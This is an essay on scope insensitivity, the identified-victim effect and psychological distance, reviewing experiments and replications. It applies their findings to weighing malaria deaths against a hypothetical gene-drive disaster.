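After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, economists argued over contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state what they would pay for something with no market price, such as an unspoiled coast. In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues, funded by Exxon, tested the method in the best-known experiment on willingness to pay. They told separate groups that migrating birds were dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil and asked what their households would pay for nets to cover the ponds. The groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

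A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the payment by 10%, so the amount a household would pay per bird fell from four cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. *Scope neglect* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's explanation that the question brings to mind one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that people base their payment mostly on this picture, which is the same for any number of birds.

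The Hindu treats the experiment as proof of the bias, but economists who defend such surveys have contested it. The questionnaire also gave the birds as a share of the population: much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2%. Respondents who paid attention to the percentages would have seen a very small number whichever group they were in. They were mall shoppers who filled in a form and had to name a sum without prompting, which tends to produce round figures and a few enormous ones. Such noisy answers could easily have hidden a true difference between the groups.

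Later surveys did find that quantity affects what people will pay. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed more than thirty studies that had offered different amounts of a good to separate groups. In a large majority of them, people would pay significantly more for the larger amount. This refutes the claim that quantity has no effect on survey answers, but it doesn't show that the amount people will pay rises in proportion to quantity. Desvousges and others have since replied that many of the increases are too small to be believable measures of value.

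Limited budgets also keep payments from rising in proportion to the number of lives saved, even when people value each life equally. A household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 to save 200,000 at the same rate, and most households can't. Willingness to pay is therefore a poor guide to how much people think a life is worth. This limit doesn't apply to a government choosing between two programmes that cost the same, so experiments that hold the cost fixed are more useful here.

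### Saving 4,500 people from a small camp or a large one

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) held the cost and the number of lives saved constant and varied only the number of people in danger. They expected people to value saving the same number of lives less when more lives were at risk in total, an effect they called psychophysical numbing. The name comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with physical stimuli. A candle makes a large difference in a dark room but no noticeable one in sunlight.

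In their first study, 54 economics students imagined that they were officials of a small developing country. They compared a road programme, a jobs programme and two programmes for Rwandan refugees dying of cholera in Zaire, all of about equal cost. Each refugee programme would supply clean water and save 4,500 people, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students never saw the two refugee programmes side by side. They rated each against the road and jobs programmes on a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The programme for the small camp scored 0.45 on average and the one for the large camp −0.20.

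When the researchers then asked outright where it was better to save the 4,500, 44% of the students chose the small camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the large camp. Nearly all the students had just confirmed that the number saved would be the same. Few seem to have chosen the small camp because of practical problems, such as riots over scarce water or reinfection in a crowded camp. Only one student mentioned riots, and seven mentioned contagion, some of them as a reason to help the larger camp.

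The second study tested this more carefully. In it, 162 University of Oregon students decided whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would raise the share of the need that was met by 45 percentage points in the small camp, for example from 5% to 50%, but by only two points in the large camp. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated its benefit at 6.46 for the small camp and 4.54 for the large one. They would have sent it to the small camp 93% of the time and to the large camp 59% of the time. The analysis left out students who thought the plane would save more people in the small camp.

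The researchers also varied whether the plane's equipment was certain to work or had a 60% chance of working. An official trying to save as many people as possible should care a great deal about the equipment's reliability and not at all about the size of the camp. The lower reliability cuts the expected number of lives saved by 40%, but it reduced the average rating by 0.34 points, while camp size changed the rating by 1.92 points.

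In the third study, 165 students imagined running a medical foundation and stated how many lives a treatment must save in a year to deserve $10 million, for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people. About 65% demanded more lives for the deadlier diseases, and their median rose from 9,000 to 60,000 to 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number for all three diseases, and their median was only 100.

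Much of this bias disappeared when the same students saw the options together. They ranked treatments that would save 10,000 of 15,000 victims, 15,000 of 160,000, or 20,000 of 290,000. A majority ranked them by the number of lives saved, and about 16% by the proportion. The paper *Pseudoinefficacy* suggests that people can't tell whether 4,500 is a large number of lives to save until they have something to compare it with. People who see one programme alone can compare the lives saved only with the number at risk, while people who see two programmes together can compare the lives each would save.

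*Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. The plane study replicated twice, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.24, compared with 0.55 in the original. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation in the answers that camp size accounts for once other factors are set aside. The study with roads and jobs failed to replicate in all three attempts. Each time, people significantly favoured saving a smaller proportion, the reverse of the original result, with effect sizes of 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13.

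These results should count for more than the originals because they come from nearly 5,000 participants rather than a few hundred. On this evidence, the number at risk affects people's judgments, but the direction of the effect depends on the task. Ziano and colleagues list the comparison procedure, political ideology, knowledge and a preference for one's own country among the possible causes. Plausibly, people comparing refugees with roads ask which problem is more serious, and a camp of 250,000 looks more serious than one of 11,000. People rating the plane alone may instead ask how much good it would do, and meeting 2% of the need looks like very little.

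People usually discuss gene drives in the second way, as a single proposal. Supporters are therefore likely to get a better reception if they say a drive would halve malaria deaths than if they say it would reduce deaths worldwide by half a percent, although the number of children saved is the same.

People may also endorse one rule and follow another. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) showed 41 participants recruited from the University of Vienna three ways of dividing food aid according to the number of hungry people. Most preferred aid to rise in proportion to that number. The same people then chose between feeding 102 of 115 starving people and feeding 105 of 247, and most chose to feed the 102. The sample was small and the options differed by only three lives, so the study illustrates the inconsistency more than it measures it.

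### One victim or many

A stronger claim is that total help falls as the number of victims grows, so that a thousand people in danger receive less help than one person would. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued for this effect, which he calls psychic numbing. He attributes it to the failure of mass murder statistics, however large, to produce the feelings that move people to act (Slovic, 2006).

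The idea draws on the identified-victim effect, the tendency to do more for identified people than for statistical ones. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, tested a very weak form of it. In a laboratory, people gave more to others who had lost money if the losers had already been picked at random than if they were about to be, though they learned nothing else about them. In a field test, people gave more to a housing charity when it had already chosen the family it would help. In a later experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and let them donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

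This is among the most famous results in the psychology of charity, but it has not held up. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the Rokia experiment, which found an effect size of zero, with an upper limit of 0.003. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results on identified victims and found a correlation with giving of only 0.05. A later reanalysis corrected for journals' preference for positive results and cut the correlation to 0.002, effectively zero.

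In an experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, Israeli students read about one or eight sick children who would die unless donors raised a large sum for a drug. Some students saw the children's names and pictures. Students offered the most to a single child with a name and picture. When researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, who could give up to $5 of an imaginary payment, the average gift was about $3 for one child or eight, with or without names. Many people gave the full $5, which may have hidden some differences.

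*The elusive power of the individual victim* found that appeals focusing on one victim and appeals focusing on many were equally effective. The largest opposing meta-analysis, by Marcus Butts and colleagues, found across 41 studies that people help larger groups less, according to *Epidemiology of compassion*. A similar pattern appears in judgments of wrongdoing, where no one has to give anything. *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* reports that people judged a harmful act less severe and less immoral when it affected several people than when it affected one, even when the people judging were among the victims.

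The evidence that people help less as the number of victims grows is thus contradictory, and the effect is probably small where it exists. But the failed replications don't show that people respond properly to numbers. If people give no more to save eight dying children than to save one, their giving is still almost completely insensitive to the number of lives at stake.

Part of the identified-victim effect may itself be numbing. Jenni and Loewenstein examined four possible causes and concluded that the most important is the share of the at-risk group that a rescue would save. A lone trapped miner is the entire group at risk, so a rescue saves 100% of it. Nearly everyone on either side of the gene-drive decision is a statistical victim, so the effect gives neither side much of an advantage. If anything, it would favour preventing the known deaths, because a charity can photograph a child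 with malaria, but nobody can yet identify the victims of a future disaster.

Aid budgets are hard to interpret, though they look like better evidence than small donations in a survey. Dickert and colleagues compare the earthquake in Haiti and the floods in Pakistan, both in 2010. Haiti received over $3 billion for about 3 million people affected, and Pakistan $2.2 billion for 20 million, so Haiti received about ten times as much per person affected. They acknowledge that aid may have been more available or more efficient in Pakistan. A larger problem is that the result depends on whether aid is divided by people affected or by deaths. The earthquake killed at least 100,000 people and the floods about 2,000, so Pakistan received far more per death.

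### The language of large death tolls

Laboratory studies ask people about imaginary situations, and the participants may guess what the experimenter wants. In *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues instead studied how people write about real deaths. They searched 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, 5.5 million online news articles from 2010 to 2016 and 73 million comments from Reddit's politics and world news forums. A program found about 118,000 mentions of death by picking out every text in which a number came directly before one of 130 phrases such as "people died". Human readers checked a sample and agreed with the program on the number of deaths in 94% to 98% of cases.

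The researchers then measured the emotional tone of each text by averaging the ratings of its words, leaving out the death phrase itself. The ratings came from a list of nearly 14,000 English words that volunteers had scored from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive).

In both sets of news articles, texts about 10 to 99 deaths were the most negative, and texts about 1,000 or more deaths were the least negative of those that mentioned deaths. The pattern held after controlling for the cause of death, which matters because writers use much more negative words about terrorism and murder than about floods. On Reddit, the tone did not change reliably with the number of deaths. In all three collections, though, the words grew less intense as the death toll rose.

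These differences are extremely small. In the online news articles, going from one death to a thousand makes the tone about 0.03 points more positive on the nine-point scale. The sample is large enough to be confident that the difference exists, but no reader would notice it.

Calmer language does not prove that writers feel less. Bhatia and colleagues point out that they cannot observe a writer's emotions, and that journalists follow editorial guidelines. An article about thousands of deaths is also likely to spend more of its length on governments, causes and history, using neutral vocabulary. But the study does show that the language of news does not become steadily more emotional as deaths increase, so a newspaper's choice of words will do little to help readers distinguish 600 malaria deaths from 600,000.

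### Why a common problem can seem mild

In research on donations, the number of victims does not move people. *The bigger the problem the littler* (Eskreis-Winkler, Troncoso Peres and Fishbach, 2025) found that it can also change what people believe. Across 15 studies with 2,636 participants, people who learned how many others had a problem concluded that it did less harm. The paper calls this the big problem paradox.

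Kellogg Insight's *Why Big Problems Can Feel Small* (2025) describes several of the studies. More than 300 residents of Chicago read about a building that had violated a safety code, a restaurant that had failed a health inspection or a toddler without a measles vaccination. They estimated the chance of harm on a scale from 1 to 100, then gave lower estimates after learning how common the problem was (over 10,000 buildings in the city, for example). About 120 people at a pharmaceutical conference made similar estimates for a patient who doesn't take medication as prescribed. After reading that 75% of patients don't, they thought the patient less likely to end up in hospital. The effect persisted when the researchers paid participants for accurate answers.

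The effect also appeared when participants gave only one rating, so it isn't caused only by asking people twice. Some participants in that study read that 1.2 million American children have lead poisoning. Although this is less than 2% of American children, reading the number made lead poisoning seem less severe.

Some of these inferences are reasonable. Suppose someone knows roughly how many people drunk drivers kill in a year and then learns that 4.2 million Americans drive drunk every month. The deaths are spread over more trips than that person had thought, so they should lower their estimate of the chance that any one trip ends in a death. The same reasoning fails when the risk to each person is a medical fact that doesn't depend on how many others share it. In one study described by Chicago Booth, participants estimated the chance that a woman with a particular gene mutation would develop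 breast cancer. Their first guesses were too low, and they guessed even lower after learning that over 300,000 American women carry such a mutation.

The researchers attribute this to optimism, arguing that people who think the world is generally good assume somebody has already dealt with any serious, widespread problem. To test this, they described a suburban family with chemicals in its tap water. Participants who learned that the chemicals were common were more confident that the family would stay healthy and that the government had checked the water.

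If this explanation is right, the effect should weaken where people do not expect safety. Chicago Booth reports that it vanished when the family lived in a poor community, while Kellogg Insight reports that it only became less pronounced. Most malaria victims live in places that few people in rich countries would assume to be safe, so the big problem paradox may explain neglect of malaria less well than neglect of drunk driving.

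A large number of cases can lead people to believe that each case is mild. A person who reads that there were 287 million cases of malaria in 2025 may conclude that the disease is usually mild, and would be right, since about one case in 450 is fatal. That does not make the total number of deaths small. The count of 634,000 deaths already accounts for the disease's severity, so the mildness of most cases is no reason to discount it. Funding falls far short of the need, though a reader might still assume that governments have the problem under control.

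The belief can make people less willing to help. In another of the studies, participants who learned that over 9 million American adults have chest pain each year were less inclined to get urgent care for a friend who had it. Given a choice between paying for one girl's ulcer surgery, a common operation, and another girl's rarer operation, participants preferred to pay for the rarer one. This is one of the few findings about numbers that would favour worrying about a disaster that has never happened over malaria, which is common.

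### A curve that flattens

Much of the research on numbers fits one formula. Dickert and colleagues write the response to a group of victims as *X* × *N*^*b*, where *N* is the number of victims and *X* is the response to a single one. If *b* is 1, each death adds the same amount to the response. If *b* is between 0 and 1, the curve is concave, so the response still rises but each further death adds less than the one before. If *b* is 0, the number makes no difference, and if *b* is below 0, the response shrinks as the number of victims grows, as Slovic proposed for mass atrocities. The bird survey gives a *b* of about 0.02.

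People's judgments of wars fall in the concave range. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the size of wars by their death tolls. The value of *b* was 0.32, so a war that kills nine times as many people seems only about twice as large. When participants saw the same tolls as deaths per day, *b* was 0.99, meaning that judged size rose almost in proportion to deaths.

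Researchers disagree about why the curve flattens. In an article for the British Academy, the psychologist Christopher Olivola attributes it to experience. Most fatal events kill few people, so people can compare a small toll with many other cases but a large one with hardly any. If he is right, sensitivity should differ between countries according to the death tolls people are used to hearing about. *The Risks We Dread* offers another account for threats to one's own community, in which fear should rise between a risk that would kill 10 people and one that would kill 100, then stay about the same for 1,000. On either account, a disaster that killed 100 million people would be far along the flat part of the curve.

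The malaria comparison changes a great deal if an official judges by felt badness instead of the number of deaths. With *b* at 0.5, felt badness is the square root of the toll, which is about 796 for a year of malaria (634,000 deaths) and 10,000 for the disaster (100 million deaths). The disaster therefore feels about 13 times as bad as a year of malaria, although it would kill 158 times as many people. If the official still weighs probabilities correctly, the break-even probability for a drive that averts 3.17 million deaths becomes (3.17 million/100 million)^*b*.

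| Value of *b* | How much worse 100 million deaths seem than 634,000 | Break-even probability for the drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every death counts equally) | 158 times | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 13 times | 18% |
| 0.32 (judgments of wars) | 5 times | 33% |
| 0.02 (the bird survey) | 1.1 times | 93% |

Insensitivity to numbers therefore leads people to underweight the imagined disaster more than the known toll, because the disaster is larger. Alone, this bias should make people too willing to release the mosquitoes. An official with *b* = 0.5 would be expected to accept more than five times the risk the benchmark allows.

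### What would make people cautious anyway

Many people are still reluctant, so something else must outweigh the effect of the curve. The official who refused the drive at a 0.1% chance of 100 million deaths implicitly gave each malaria death a weight of 1/32. If that official's feelings follow the square root of the number of deaths, the refusal is much harder to explain, because the felt benefit of the drive is 1,780 (the square root of 3.17 million) and the felt harm of the risk is 10 (0.1% of 10,000, the square root of 100 million). To refuse, the official would have to react 178 times as strongly to one victim of the disaster as to one victim of malaria, or believe that the disaster is 178 times as likely as stated.

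The result can change if the two sides have different starting points. Prospect theory, the account of choice under risk by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, measures gains and losses from a reference point, and the result depends heavily on that point. Someone who sees the drive as a small reduction in the 620 million deaths from all causes over ten years would compare the square root of that total with the square root of 616.8 million. The difference is about 64, instead of 1,780. If the same person imagines the disaster on its own, with a felt badness of 10,000, the break-even probability falls to 0.64%, a fifth of the benchmark, so the person is now too cautious.

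This works only if people treat the two sides differently. If they also measured the disaster against the same 620 million deaths, it would add about 1,930 to felt badness, and the break-even probability would return to 3.3%. Insensitivity to numbers can therefore produce excessive caution if people see the known deaths as a small part of a larger toll and the speculative deaths as a separate catastrophe. The plane experiment makes the first perception plausible, because students discounted 1,500 lives for being a small share of the need. But none of these experiments compared a recurring toll with an unprecedented disaster, so the combination is a conjecture.

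A preference for high proportions could have a similar effect. Refusing the drive eliminates all the risk it would create, while releasing it would remove about half of malaria deaths. A person who likes to solve problems completely will find refusal more satisfying, much as most of the Viennese participants preferred feeding 102 of 115 people. The other possible explanations do not involve the formula's exponent. Distance from the victims and the sense that causing a death is worse than allowing one would alter *X*, the response to a single victim, and dread may distort the probability.

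### Should each further death count for less?

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues hold that in most circumstances "a life is a life", so the value of saving 100 people should not depend on how many others remain in danger, or on whether those 100 people are the first or the last that a relief effort saves. The point about order is the basis of a strong argument against any curve that flattens.

Suppose an official values each rescue at the square root of the number of people it saves. A single rescue of 10,000 people is worth 100. If two hospitals each save 5,000 of those people, the total is about 141, and if a hundred villages each save 100, the total is 1,000, even though the same people survive in every case. Worse, a hundred rescues that save two people each are also worth about 141, so the official would rather save 200 people in a hundred small operations than 10,000 in one large operation.

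The known deaths in the malaria example are especially easy to divide. Counted as one annual toll, they have a felt badness of 796. Counted day by day, about 1,740 deaths have a felt badness of 42, and 365 such days add up to about 15,200, which is worse than the disaster's 10,000. The official's ranking of malaria and the disaster would therefore depend on whether the statistics arrived daily or yearly. People judge wars almost in proportion to their death tolls when they see deaths per day, which suggests that this effect also occurs in real judgments.

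A death in a large disaster matters as much as a death in a smaller event. The people who die lose as much, and their relatives may lose more, since the neighbours who might have helped them are dead too. There are sound reasons for spending to rise more slowly than the number of deaths, but they don't concern the worth of the lives. A household's budget is limited, and aid in a crowded camp may do less good than the plan assumed. An official should include these limits in the estimate of costs and lives saved, and then count each life equally.

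In his 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher John Taurek argued that an outcome is not worse simply because more people die. He imagined having a supply of a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five people, who need a fifth each. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of them an equal chance. In his view, an outcome can be worse for one person or another, but no one suffers the loss of five lives, because each person who dies loses only one.

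Derek Parfit replied the following year in *Innumerate Ethics*. He agreed that nobody experiences the sum of several people's suffering, but he denied that this makes the sum unimportant. He argued that equal concern requires saving the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek's coin toss gives every person the same chance, but the extra people make no difference to the odds, which would be the same if there were five million of them.

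Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have tried to justify saving the greater number without adding up losses. They suggested that one person's claim balances one claim on the other side, so the remaining people break the tie. If those people made no difference, the official would be treating the case as though they weren't there. Michael Otsuka has objected that this argument still relies on addition, because a tie-breaker counts only in combination with the claim it joins. Even if he is right, his objection applies to this argument and not to Parfit's reply.

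Taurek's position would not help an official who wants to refuse the drive, because it doesn't give less weight to each further death and offers no reason to favour the possible victims of the disaster over the children with malaria. It is also hard to apply when nobody knows who is in either group, which is a general problem for the ethics of statistical persons.

There is a better case for counting some deaths more heavily as the total rises. Dickert and colleagues describe a rule under which deaths count equally until the toll threatens the survival of the group, after which each further death counts for more. The loss of the group is then a harm in addition to the deaths. For humanity as a whole, 100 million deaths would be just over 1% of the population, far below any plausible threshold, so the rule does not change the 3.2% figure. It could apply to a disaster concentrated in a small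 country or among a single people, but an official who relied on it would need some reason to think that a failed gene drive would cause such a disaster.

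## Deaths far away and deaths that recur every year

How strongly people respond to a death may depend on where and when it happens and whether it surprises them. Most people in the rich countries that fund much of the world's malaria research live far from malaria deaths, which number in the hundreds of thousands every year. They may care less because the deaths are distant and recur every year. The imagined gene-drive disaster is also remote, because it lies in the future and may never happen, so people may care less about it too.

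### Construal-level theory

Psychological distance is how far something seems from oneself. *Climate Change From a Distance* describes the four kinds that psychologists usually distinguish, which are distance in time, place, social relation (an event happens to a stranger, not a friend) and likelihood.

Construal-level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began to develop in the late 1990s, holds that all four kinds of distance affect thought in the same way. The more distant something seems, the more abstractly people think about it. A year before a wedding, guests think about love and celebration, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

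Writers who apply the theory to distant suffering argue that people think of distant victims as a "disease burden" and not as feverish children, and that such abstract thoughts arouse less feeling and so weaken concern. If so, one mechanism would explain the neglect of foreign children, future generations and unlikely disasters, and campaigners could correct all three by describing the victims more vividly. But abstract thinking doesn't necessarily weaken concern. Some of the theory's researchers think that people rely more on their values when they think abstractly, which could strengthen concern in anyone who believes that all lives count equally.

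### A test in 27 countries

Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested the first step with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Each participant took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance, and read a version that made events seem either near or far. In the experiment on time, for example, people imagined doing things tomorrow or next year. Participants then chose between two descriptions of everyday actions, one saying how the action is done and the other why. For "locking a door", the choices were putting a key in the lock or securing the house. Choosing more "why" descriptions counted as thinking more abstractly.

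The table gives the effects as *d*, the difference between the near and far groups in standard deviations. A positive number fits the theory. The experiments on time and place repeated earlier studies. The researchers found no suitable study to repeat for the other two, so they adapted the same method.

| Kind of distance | Original effect | New effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
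| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Likelihood | – | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Social relation | – | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |

The largest effect in the predicted direction was tiny. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. The effects of place and likelihood were too small to distinguish from zero.

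The social result has the wrong sign because of a flaw in the scale. Calderon and colleagues had other volunteers rate the descriptions and found that the abstract ones also sounded more flattering. "Securing the house" sounds more purposeful than "putting a key in the lock". Participants described people close to them more kindly, which on this scale meant more abstractly. When the researchers controlled for how flattering each description was, the effect shrank to 0.006.

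SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reported repeating 20 randomly chosen published studies with 2.5 times as many participants, 6,513 in all. Nineteen failed to replicate. Calderon (2020) had already reported failed replications of two studies of likelihood with a few dozen participants at most, and had advised against treating likelihood as a psychological distance until further tests supported it.

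Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, objecting that the 27-country project included many inattentive people and many who were not reading in their native language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that some versions did not make events seem clearly near or far. They also reanalysed some of the data and ran a new experiment, and both showed an effect of time.

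Part of this reply is convincing. About 17% of the participants failed a comprehension question, which is a large share, although the effect of time was still 0.08 without them. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood found a larger effect with a more carefully controlled experiment. They had students spend a minute imagining their lives either the next day or a year later, and excluded those who entered the wrong date. The effect among the remaining 485 was 0.28, less than a third of the original 0.92, which came from an experiment with 32 people.

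Distance in time may therefore make people think slightly more abstractly under good conditions, but the evidence for similar effects of place and likelihood is much weaker. A shift of about one answer in 25 poorly explains why donors and governments leave most of the estimated need for malaria control unmet. These experiments also measured only how people describe actions such as locking a door. People might still give distant lives less weight for other reasons, and researchers have tested that more directly by asking people to choose between lives.

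### Lives now and lives later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked more than 3,000 American households whether the government should choose a pollution-control programme that would save 100 people now or one with the same cost that would save 200 people in 25 years. They also varied the numbers and dates. The median respondent treated saving six people in 25 years, or about 45 people in 100 years, as equivalent to saving one person today. Nearly half preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 people in 100 years.

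Many people who always chose the present gave reasons that had little to do with the worth of a future life. In a survey about programmes 25 to 100 years away, 31% of them said better technology would save people by then, and 15% said the future is uncertain. These people may value a life in 2050 as much as a life today but doubt that the later programme will be needed or will work. In a break-even calculation, their doubts belong in the estimates of how many deaths each choice would prevent or cause. Another 32% said one should live day by day, which is closer to a real preference for the present.

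People's answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The psychologist Shane Frederick gave 401 people different versions in 2003, and in many of them he found no preference for present lives. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one version, in which people chose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Eighty percent chose to spread the lives across generations. Graham and colleagues gave nearly 10,000 British adults a similar choice, for health policy and for flood defences, and only a minority chose the policy that most benefited their own generation.

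These results show that Cropper's figure of 45 to one is not a stable fact about how people value the future. They don't prove that people weigh all generations equally, because dividing 300 lives among three groups looks fair, and the phrase "your grandchildren's generation" brings to mind people one expects to love.

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of delay from that of uncertainty by telling participants the odds of each rescue. In one study, participants chose between a 50% chance of saving one person now and a chance, varied from 0% to 100%, of saving one person in 100 years. On average, they valued the two options equally when the later rescue was 58.4% certain, which implies that a life in 100 years counts for about 86% of a life now. When the later rescue was 100,000 years away, they required 65.5% certainty, so making the delay a thousand times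 longer made little difference.

In a parallel study with different participants, the later rescue would save ten people instead of one. Anyone who valued a life in 100 years at 86% of a life now should have accepted that rescue at about 6% certainty. On average, participants required 51.8%, which implies that each future life counts for about a tenth of a present one. Participants seem to have compared the two percentages and mostly ignored the number of people, the same insensitivity to scope that Desvousges found with birds. The averages cover only people whose answers switched clearly from one option to the other, 154 of 489 in the first study and 203 of 499 in the second.

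Both studies suggest that uncertainty matters at least as much as time. Law and colleagues also ran experiments that changed how certain people were about the effects of helping future generations. The evidence suggested that greater certainty increased people's concern for those generations, not the other way round.

### Lives at home and abroad

The effect of distance is hard to study on its own because nearness usually brings other differences. A nearby victim is more likely to be a compatriot, the helper can see what is happening, and the help is more likely to arrive. In five experiments published in 2013, the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann held such differences constant and varied only the distance. Distance did not affect how strongly people thought someone was obliged to help.

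They later found, more surprisingly, that people judged the obligation to be stronger when the means of helping were close to the victims, even if the helper was far away. Participants seem to have assumed that the help would work better and that the helper was more personally involved. Both assumptions are sometimes true, and a donor can check the first. The WHO estimates that malaria control has averted 15 million deaths since 2000, which should reassure anyone who suspects that help for distant people rarely works.

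Nationality affects generosity more clearly than distance does. Angelo Romano and colleagues (2021) had about 18,000 people in 42 countries play games in which each player could give up money to benefit a partner. In nearly every country, players were more generous to compatriots than to foreigners. The sums were small and no lives were at stake, but the size of national aid budgets suggests that the preference persists when the stakes are higher.

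In 2005 the economists Wojciech Kopczuk, Joel Slemrod and Shlomo Yitzhaki estimated how little Americans would have to care about foreigners to justify the level of US foreign aid. If aid reached its intended recipients, the budget implied that the welfare of a person in the poorest countries counted for as little as 1/2,000 of an American's. They pointed out that the same budget would make sense for a more generous country that expected much of the aid to be wasted. The implied weight therefore can't show whether a country cares little about foreigners or doubts that aid will reach them, just as it can't show why an official refused a gene drive.

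The cost of saving a life varies just as widely. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death on American roads at about $13 million, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that good malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. If American officials valued a foreign child's life at even 1% of the domestic figure, they would value these programmes at 26 times their cost. The $13 million reflects what Americans would pay to reduce their own risks, so the gap does not measure the government's moral views exactly, but it is too large to be explained by any plausible estimate of waste.

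### The disaster is remote too

Distance alone may not explain why people reject gene drives. Most of the children a drive would save are poor, foreign and far from the people debating it, but the victims of a gene-drive disaster are remote too, since the disaster would probably take years to develop and might never happen.

If an official discounts later deaths as the median American did in Cropper's surveys, a death 25 years from now counts one-sixth as much as a death today. The deaths the drive averts over the next ten years count, on average, a little over half as much as deaths today, so the 3.17 million averted deaths are equivalent to about 1.67 million deaths today. The table shows the break-even probability for a disaster that kills 100 million people, by when it strikes.

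| Time until the disaster | Deaths then that count as one death now | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7% |
| 10 years | 3 | 5% |
| 25 years | 6 | 10% |
| 50 years | 11 | 18% |
| 100 years | 45 | 75% |

The equal-weight benchmark is 3.2%. If the disaster is more than about four years away, an official who discounts the future should be more willing to release the mosquitoes than someone who counts all deaths equally. Discounting favours caution only if the disaster would come sooner than that.

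If all the malaria deaths are foreign, giving less weight to foreign deaths favours caution only when some of the disaster's victims would live at home. Let *w* be the weight that an official gives to a foreign death compared with a death at home, and let *s* be the share of the disaster's victims who live at home. The break-even probability is then *w* × *aDT* divided by *H* × (*s* + *w*(1 − *s*)). If the disaster would kill only foreigners, *s* is 0, *w* cancels out, and the threshold stays at 3.2% for any *w* above 0. Most of the harms that risk assessors have identified for *Anopheles gambiae*, including a resurgence of malaria, would happen in Africa and so fit this case.

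The threshold falls only if the disaster reaches the official's own country. Suppose officials in rich countries, which have about a sixth of the world's people, give equal weight to deaths in any rich country and a tenth of that weight to deaths elsewhere. If the disaster killed the same proportion of people everywhere, the threshold would be about 1.3%. If it killed only people in rich countries, the threshold would be 0.32%, but it is hard to imagine an African mosquito causing such a disaster. If the worldwide disaster were 50 years away and officials also discounted future deaths, the threshold would rise to about 7%, more than twice the benchmark.

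Multiplying by *p*, the probability of the disaster, already gives an unlikely disaster less weight. An official who also cares less about the disaster because it seems hypothetical is discounting it twice and would accept too much risk. Someone who refuses the gene drive because of distance must feel closer to the possible victims of an unprecedented disaster than to the children who will die of malaria this year. Vivid stories can make a disaster feel close, but then the stories cause the refusal, and distance would have reduced their effect.

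### Why recurring deaths drop out of the news

Malaria deaths would probably receive little attention even if they happened nearby, because they happen all the time. In a 1965 study of foreign news in Norwegian papers, Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge argued that an event is more likely to become news if it unfolds between two editions, as a murder can but a slow change in a country's death rate cannot. Surprising events are also more likely to become news, and people expect malaria to kill many people every year. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami dominated the news for weeks after killing about 230,000 people, which is roughly how many malaria kills every nineteen weeks.

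The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg showed in 2007 that American television news coverage affects whether the US government sends disaster relief. They studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Serious disasters attract both coverage and relief, so to isolate the effect of coverage they looked at disasters that happened when something unrelated, such as the Olympic Games, was filling the news. These disasters were less likely to receive relief. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

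The Olympics have no effect on how much disaster victims need help, so the most plausible explanation is that the coverage itself influenced officials. The study also found that, to have the same chance of network coverage, a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 times as many people as a volcano, and a disaster in Africa about forty times as many as a similar one in Eastern Europe. Like a food shortage, malaria kills poor people gradually, and most of its victims are in Africa.

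The study covered decisions about emergency relief, and television coverage may affect health budgets less. In 2002, governments created the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has spent billions of dollars on diseases that seldom make headlines. Institutions with regular budgets can keep funding work on a problem after reporters have moved on, but those budgets are easier to cut when the public is paying little attention.

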